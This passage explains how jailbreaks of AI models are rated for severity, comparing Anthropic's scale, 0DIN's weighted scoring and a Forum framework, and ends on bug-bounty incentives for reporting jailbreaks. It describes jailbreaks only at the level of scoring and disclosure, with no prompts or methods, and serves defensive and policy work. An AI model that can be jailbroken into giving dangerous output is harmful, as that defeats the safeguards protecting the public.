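A jailbreak's score can also change while the model stays the same. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and gets the full score once somebody posts it. Its capability gain falls as other tools catch up. A developer who scored a jailbreak only on the day of the report could easily have the wrong priority a month later.

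Other scoring systems use different criteria for how serious a jailbreak is. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of its score to the share of developers whose models a jailbreak affects and 15% to the share of models. The remaining 60% is split equally between how many subjects it works for and the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has 80% quality gets 6.95 out of 10. The score reflects how hard it would be to avoid the problem by switching models, but not whether the answers add anything to existing tools. A jailbreak that got every company's model to give common knowledge could score close to 10 on this system and zero on the Forum's first criterion.

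Attackers who need only one success are the hardest case for the Anthropic and Forum scales, because a narrow, secret jailbreak that only an expert can use scores low on three of the four criteria. Anthropic allows for this by letting staff raise the level when a single output is serious enough. The Forum's framework is still a first version. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime.

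Ratings help only with jailbreaks that developers hear about. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that companies must give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find, and Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Someone who has already found a jailbreak worth $1,000 over its remaining life should prefer a $1,500 reward for reporting it. But that reward would not persuade anyone to start a search that costs $4,000, or tempt an attacker whose single success is worth $50,000.
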